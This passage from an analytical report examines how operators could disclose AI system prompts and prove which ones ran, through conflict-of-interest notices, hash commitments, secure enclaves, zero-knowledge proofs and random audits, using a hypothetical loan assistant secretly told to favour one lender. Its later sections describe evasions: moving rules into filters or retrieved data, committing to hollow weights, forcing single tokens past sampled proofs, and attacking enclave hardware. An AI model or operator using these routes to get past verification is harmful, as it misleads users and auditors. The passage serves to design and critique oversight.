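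Lin and colleagues overstate the ruling when they say it "established" the legal responsibility of whoever controls the system prompt, because Chinese judgments don't generally bind other courts. The case was also about prohibited content, so the court had no advertising claim to compare with the prompt. Its reasoning is still useful by analogy. A recommendation to a borrower could lean towards Lender A for many reasons, but an instruction in the prompt to favour that lender would connect the recommendation to the operator's choice.

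### Users' wishes and operators' objections

The best evidence that users want disclosure is a 2026 survey by Neumann, Pi and Singh, who also analysed 1,309 real system prompts, according to RC Trust. Of the 109 people surveyed, 89% wanted more transparency. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so a large majority would still favour it. Lin and colleagues add that over 70% gave trust as their main reason.

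The survey provides less evidence about what kind of disclosure would work. Participants could say they wanted transparency without any effort, but reading a prompt takes time. They cared most when instructions affected transparency, privacy, bias and their own control. This supports telling people about those instructions more strongly than it supports showing them every instruction.

Operators' security objection to publishing whole prompts has some merit. When Anthropic released its own, some people in the industry warned that attackers might exploit them, though ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* suggests that the release did not greatly increase the threat. Attackers can often extract a prompt anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps it from people who follow the rules. Attackers gain nothing from learning that an assistant has been instructed to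 favor Lender A.

Trade secrets are a better reason for withholding text. GSA's June draft exempted them from the documentation contractors had to provide, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A broad exemption would let the loan assistant's operator call the line about Lender A a trade secret, and it might be one, since a competitor could want to know about the arrangement. Under the European court's sensible solution, the company shows the disputed part to an official, who decides how much the other side needs to see.

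Length is a more serious obstacle to public release than either of these. In Lin and colleagues' collection, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025, or roughly 5,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. Most of the text would be irrelevant to a borrower, who may stop reading before reaching any mention of Lender A. For example, RC Trust mentions that OpenAI told its coding tool, Codex, to avoid talking about goblins, trolls and raccoons unless absolutely necessary, reportedly because the model kept mentioning goblins. Journalists and researchers do read such texts, however, and one of them can alert everybody else.

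The hardest objection to answer is that operators could move a rule somewhere the disclosure doesn't cover. If operators had to publish system prompts, the loan assistant's operator could delete the line about Lender A and put the same preference into a filter, the retrieved table of rates or the model's training. The published prompt would then be complete and accurate but still misleading. GSA's draft list of routes was one response, but a list can omit new ones. A better response is to require operators to disclose what the product does, wherever the rule is.

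### A notice for the loan assistant

An operator could do this in a short statement of its conflicts of interest. Suppose Lender A pays the loan assistant's operator a commission. The notice might read:

> We earn a commission when you take out a loan with Lender A. If another lender's rate is lower than Lender A's by a quarter of a percentage point or less, this assistant still recommends Lender A. On a five-year loan of $10,000, that could cost you about $70. We compare only 12 lenders. Typing "show all" lists all 12 offers in order of cost. We last changed these rules on 1 December 2026.

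A borrower can read this notice in half a minute. It reveals none of the operator's design work, and it would be equally true if a filter produced the preference. It is also much more specific than Trivago's opaque notice about compensation, because it states who pays, when the payment matters and what it could cost.

Writing the notice would require the operator to learn how its own product behaves. The prompt uses the phrase "when offers are close" without defining "close", so the threshold depends on the model. To state a figure in the notice, the operator would have to test the assistant with many pairs of offers or replace the vague instruction with an exact one.

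The notice should appear next to the recommendation, where the borrower decides. An operator that publishes it would have to stop advertising the assistant as "unbiased", since the notice contradicts that claim. Some operators would rather drop the preference than disclose it publicly, which would be good for borrowers.

An operator can disclose only the rules it knows about. If the model favours Lender A because of its training data, the operator might honestly leave this out of its notice. A purchasing agency or regulator could also require the operator to run paired tests of its main recommendations and report any large bias, intended or not.

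A dishonest operator could publish a false notice, but this would be riskier than using a slogan. An auditor could ask the assistant about offers that differ by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than the notice's quarter-point limit. If the assistant still preferred the more expensive loan from Lender A, the notice would be wrong. The operator could not call the limit puffery, because it is a specific factual claim about price.

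## Proving which instructions a service ran

Disclosing a prompt doesn't prove that it produced the answers users received. The loan assistant's operator could pass a confidential review with one prompt and run another. Publishing a prompt, as xAI did in its Grok repository, has the same weakness. A paired test might reveal the preference for Lender A, but it can't show which prompt produced an answer.

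Cryptography and secure hardware can at least partly close this gap, but so far engineers have used them mostly to prove which model ran or to keep conversations private.

### Hashes, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, a widely used hash function. An operator can therefore publish the hash of its prompt today and reveal the text next year, and anyone can check that the text hasn't changed. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

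Someone who suspects what a short prompt says could hash likely wordings until one matches. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number r to the prompt before hashing it:

c = Hash(prompt ∥ r)

The operator publishes c and keeps r secret until it shows somebody the prompt. The commitment proves that the operator had this prompt by the date it published c, but the operator could still have run a different one.

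A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the owner's. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and can sign a statement containing that hash. The owner can't extract the signing key, and anyone can check the signature against a public key from the chip maker or cloud company. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, reports that early enclaves had little memory and needed specially written software, but newer ones can run ordinary programs.

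A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The operator would prove a statement such as "I have a text that matches c, and this model produces this answer from that text and your question". The borrower's software could check the proof, which would not reveal the text. Such proofs take far more computing than an enclave's signature.

### A protocol for the loan assistant

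Suppose the operator runs an open-weight model on servers with enclaves. It could then combine a commitment, an enclave and a confidential auditor:

1. The operator hashes its prompt, its filter settings and the model's weights separately, adding a random number to each of the first two. It publishes the three hashes in a dated public log.
2. An auditor bound to secrecy reads the prompt and the filter settings, recomputes their hashes, and signs a statement such as "No instruction or filter in this configuration favours a lender".
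3. The enclave starts a program whose code is public, and the hardware measures it. The program loads the prompt, filter settings and model, and hashes them itself.
4. The borrower's software sends a question along with a new random number, called a nonce.
5. The enclave returns the answer with a signed record of the measurement, the three hashes, the nonce, the question and the answer.
6. The borrower's software checks the signature and compares the record with the public program, the auditor's statement, and the question and answer on the screen.

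The program's code has to be public because the hardware measures only the program, which then reports the hash of the prompt. A program could be written to load one prompt and report the hash of another. If outsiders have read the code and the measurement matches it, they know that the program reports the hash of the prompt it loaded.

The nonce stops the operator from resending an old signed answer. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that uses the same precaution and lets only an enclave read the user's messages.

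### What the borrower sees after an overnight change

Suppose the auditor approves the configuration on 1 December. On 3 December the borrower's software displays "Instructions reviewed on 1 December". At 2 a.m. on 4 December the operator adds the line about Lender A, and that morning the enclave loads the new text and signs a different prompt hash. The other two hashes are the same, so the software can display: "This assistant's instructions have changed since the last review. Its filters and model have not." The borrower learns that the auditor's statement no longer covers the instructions, but not what the new line says.

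The operator can't hide the change by leaving the old hash in the public log, because the signed record contains the new hash. If the operator runs the new prompt outside the enclave, it can't sign the answers.

However, correcting a comma also changes the hash, so the borrower gets the same warning as when the operator adds a preference for Lender A. If the operator edits its prompt twice a week and the auditor takes three days to respond, the warning will show most of the time and borrowers will learn to ignore it. The auditor would have to review small changes within hours, or before they go live.

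The software that checks the hash also has to come from someone other than the operator. If the borrower uses the operator's website, the operator writes the code that displays "reviewed" and can display it regardless of the hash. A browser or phone maker could build in the check instead.

A borrower who saves the signed record can also use it as evidence later. If a court orders the operator to produce the prompt behind that answer, only the original text and its random number will match the hash, so the operator can't substitute a less incriminating version.

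### Attesting to guardrails and audits

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system similar to this protocol. The system proves that an AI agent's answer passed through a particular guardrail, a public program that checks answers for unsafe content or factual errors. The researchers ran it in an Amazon enclave and demonstrated it with a bot on the messaging service Telegram, where users could ask for the signed proof in the chat. In 210 simulated attacks, they changed a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the proof or the answer itself, and the check caught every attempt.

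Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking a signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise have been enough, but still only about $140 a month.

The system would not catch the line about Lender A, because Jin and colleagues deliberately keep the developer's agent private, including its system prompt, and the enclave doesn't measure it. Adding the prompt's hash to the signed record looks like a fairly small change to the design. The model is harder to verify because the agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The enclave could prove what the agent sent, but not what the model's developer added on arrival, such as the hidden date and instructions that Willison found in GPT-5.

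*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to attest to an audit's result. The auditor's tests run on the model inside an enclave, which publishes the signed score in a public log. Later, each answer comes with a signature that links it to the user's question, the model and the score. The signature doesn't cover the operator's system prompt, so a model could pass the audit and then run with an instruction that the auditor never tested.

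The prototype was expensive because the enclaves it used couldn't run the model on a graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens with a small version of Llama 3.1 cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip compares the last two prices, but running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the graphics chip.

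Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which Schnabl and colleagues expect to reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead may be much lower. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests on Nvidia's H100 chip in which the enclave reduced throughput by 15.4% with one request at a time and by 2.9% with 64 at once.

No consumer chatbot appears to give its users a signed proof of its system prompt. The closest products use attestation for privacy. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, lets outsiders inspect the software on its servers. Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference propose attestation for a "private AI chatbot" so reviewers can confirm that the provider can't read users' data. Phala, which sells attested access to AI models, tells customers they need an independently obtained list of approved configurations to compare with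 the hash. For the loan assistant, the auditor's statement would serve as that list.

### IMMACULATE's random audits

Proving that a random sample of answers was computed correctly can be enough to deter cheating. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to detect three ways a company that serves a model could cheat its customers: substituting a cheaper model, running the advertised one at lower numerical precision, and charging for tokens the model never produced.

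The provider publishes a hash of the model it claims to run. As it generates each answer, it records the model's logits, the scores that determine which token comes next, and gives the user a hash of them. An auditor sends questions that look like any customer's and asks for a proof only after receiving each answer. By then the provider has committed to its logits, so it can't go back and answer with the model it claimed to run.

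To produce the proof, the provider reruns the answer on the committed model, forcing the same token at every step, and measures how far the recorded logits are from the recomputed ones. Rounding on different chips causes small differences even if the provider is honest. Large differences are more common if the provider ran the model at lower precision, and more common still if it substituted a different model.

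If the provider cheats on a share α of requests, and a proof exposes a share d of the dishonest answers, the number of proofs needed to keep the chance of escape down to η is

N = ln η / ln(1 − αd)

Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a proof exposes only 1% of dishonest answers. Reducing the provider's chance of escaping detection to 5% takes about 3,000 checked requests, regardless of how many requests the provider handles in total.

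In tests on four open-weight models, the method flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of individual answers generated at reduced precision, and between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model. Guo and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 by extrapolating from a statistical model, because none of the few thousand honest answers they tested caused an alarm.

One proposal is to audit about 3,000 requests a day and reject a provider if more than three fail. An honest provider would have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of rejection on any given day. A provider that cheated on a tenth of its requests would have at least a 30% chance of being caught each day, even if a proof exposed only 1% of its dishonest answers. If the days are independent, its chance of escaping detection for a month is below 1 in 40,000.

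Recording the logits slowed the service by 1% or less. Generating a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which hardly matters to a provider with billions of requests a day. The loan assistant might get only 2,000 questions a day, so its auditor would have to spread the 3,000 proofs over many weeks, and the operator could change the prompt several times before the audit ended.

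The researchers say the method doesn't depend on trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel enclave. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave, but it would take much more computation.

IMMACULATE covers a changed model or an inflated bill, but not a changed prompt. The provider publicly commits only to the model, and IMMACULATE excludes cheating that increases the provider's computing costs. The line about Lender A falls under that exclusion because it adds a few tokens to every request, which slightly raises the operator's costs.

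If the operator buys access to a model, the model developer receives the operator's prompt as part of the request, so the developer could pass every audit while the loan assistant recommended Lender A. If the operator runs the model itself, a hidden prompt might well cause a mismatch, because the proof would recompute the answer from the auditor's question alone. But every honest service with a private prompt would fail too, unless it committed to the prompt along with the model. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, though their random sampling would suit a system that covered prompts.

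### Zero-knowledge proofs that cover the prompt

Zero-knowledge proofs for language models have become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype they tested on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The overhead per chip is still about 72x compared with ordinary use of the same model, and 94x under the heaviest load tested.

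FlashProve proves which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes the usual design for such proofs, in which the weights are secret but the input is public. This design would suit an operator willing to show borrowers its prompt, but not one that wants to keep the prompt private.

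Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to cover hidden prompts as well. The provider publishes a single identifier that commits it to the weights, the hidden prompts and the settings for choosing tokens. Every proof checks the whole prompt against this identifier without revealing the prompt. Changing the prompt changes the identifier. In a test on a small model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones, including one with an altered system prompt.

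This is the closest match to the loan assistant's problem, but it is still too slow to use on every reply. The small model took 5.5 seconds to generate a reply, and proving that reply took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long. Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of replies, and has not yet produced a complete proof of this kind for a model with 30 billion parameters or more.

FlashProve-Next could also miss a manipulated recommendation. It checks the whole prompt but only a sample of the tokens in the answer, and it is designed by default to catch a provider only if at least half of those tokens break the committed rule for choosing them. Suppose the model is about to recommend Lender B in a 200-token answer, and the operator forces the single token that names Lender A instead. The model continues from that word, so it may supply the reasons for Lender A itself, and every later token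 follows the rule. With 105 random checks, the proof would miss the forced token about 59% of the time, and the operator could discard a failed proof and try again. Song lists such small changes among the things the system doesn't protect against.

### Rules that a valid proof can miss

Even if the enclave signs every answer and the auditor has read the whole prompt, the operator could move the preference for Lender A somewhere the enclave doesn't measure, such as the table of rates. The program could add a hash of each retrieved document to the signed record, and the auditor could later ask to see those documents. But the auditor can't approve rates before they are set, and a hash of the table doesn't show which loans are missing from it.

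A filter can go undetected if it runs inside the service but outside the measured program, for example by rewriting the answer before the enclave signs it. If a filter changed the answer after signing, the signature would no longer match, even if the change was harmless, such as removing a phone number. *AEX* (Zhang et al., 2026) proposes signed records that distinguish tampering from changes the parties have accepted, so a user could tell that a later step had changed the answer.

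A hash of the weights identifies the model but doesn't reveal what its developer trained into it. Song explains that in the Hollow-LLM attack, a provider can commit to a model whose secret weights are largely zeros or simple patterns, run it with little compute, and still produce valid proofs, because the answers do come from the committed weights.

An enclave's signature is also only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. Schnabl and colleagues list several known attacks, including ways to infer secrets from a chip's behaviour or interfere with its memory. These attacks are more worrying here than in most uses of enclaves, because the operator is the party being checked and may own the machine. Renting the enclave from a cloud company would make tampering harder, but borrowers would then have to trust that company. Running the service on chips from two makers would let users choose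 which to trust, but a flaw in either chip could expose the prompt.

Finally, the signature proves which text ran, but not that the text is neutral. The enclave would sign "When offers are close, prefer Lender A" just as it would any other prompt. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, likewise says that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. An auditor can also misjudge a line such as "Give weight to lenders with a proven service record", which sounds fair but might favour Lender A in practice.

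Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, one guardrail missed 46% of unsafe content, and its signature would have been valid even when it did. The loan assistant's operator would be similarly tempted to change "Instructions reviewed on 1 December" to "Verified unbiased". That would be a new claim of neutrality, which the signature doesn't support.
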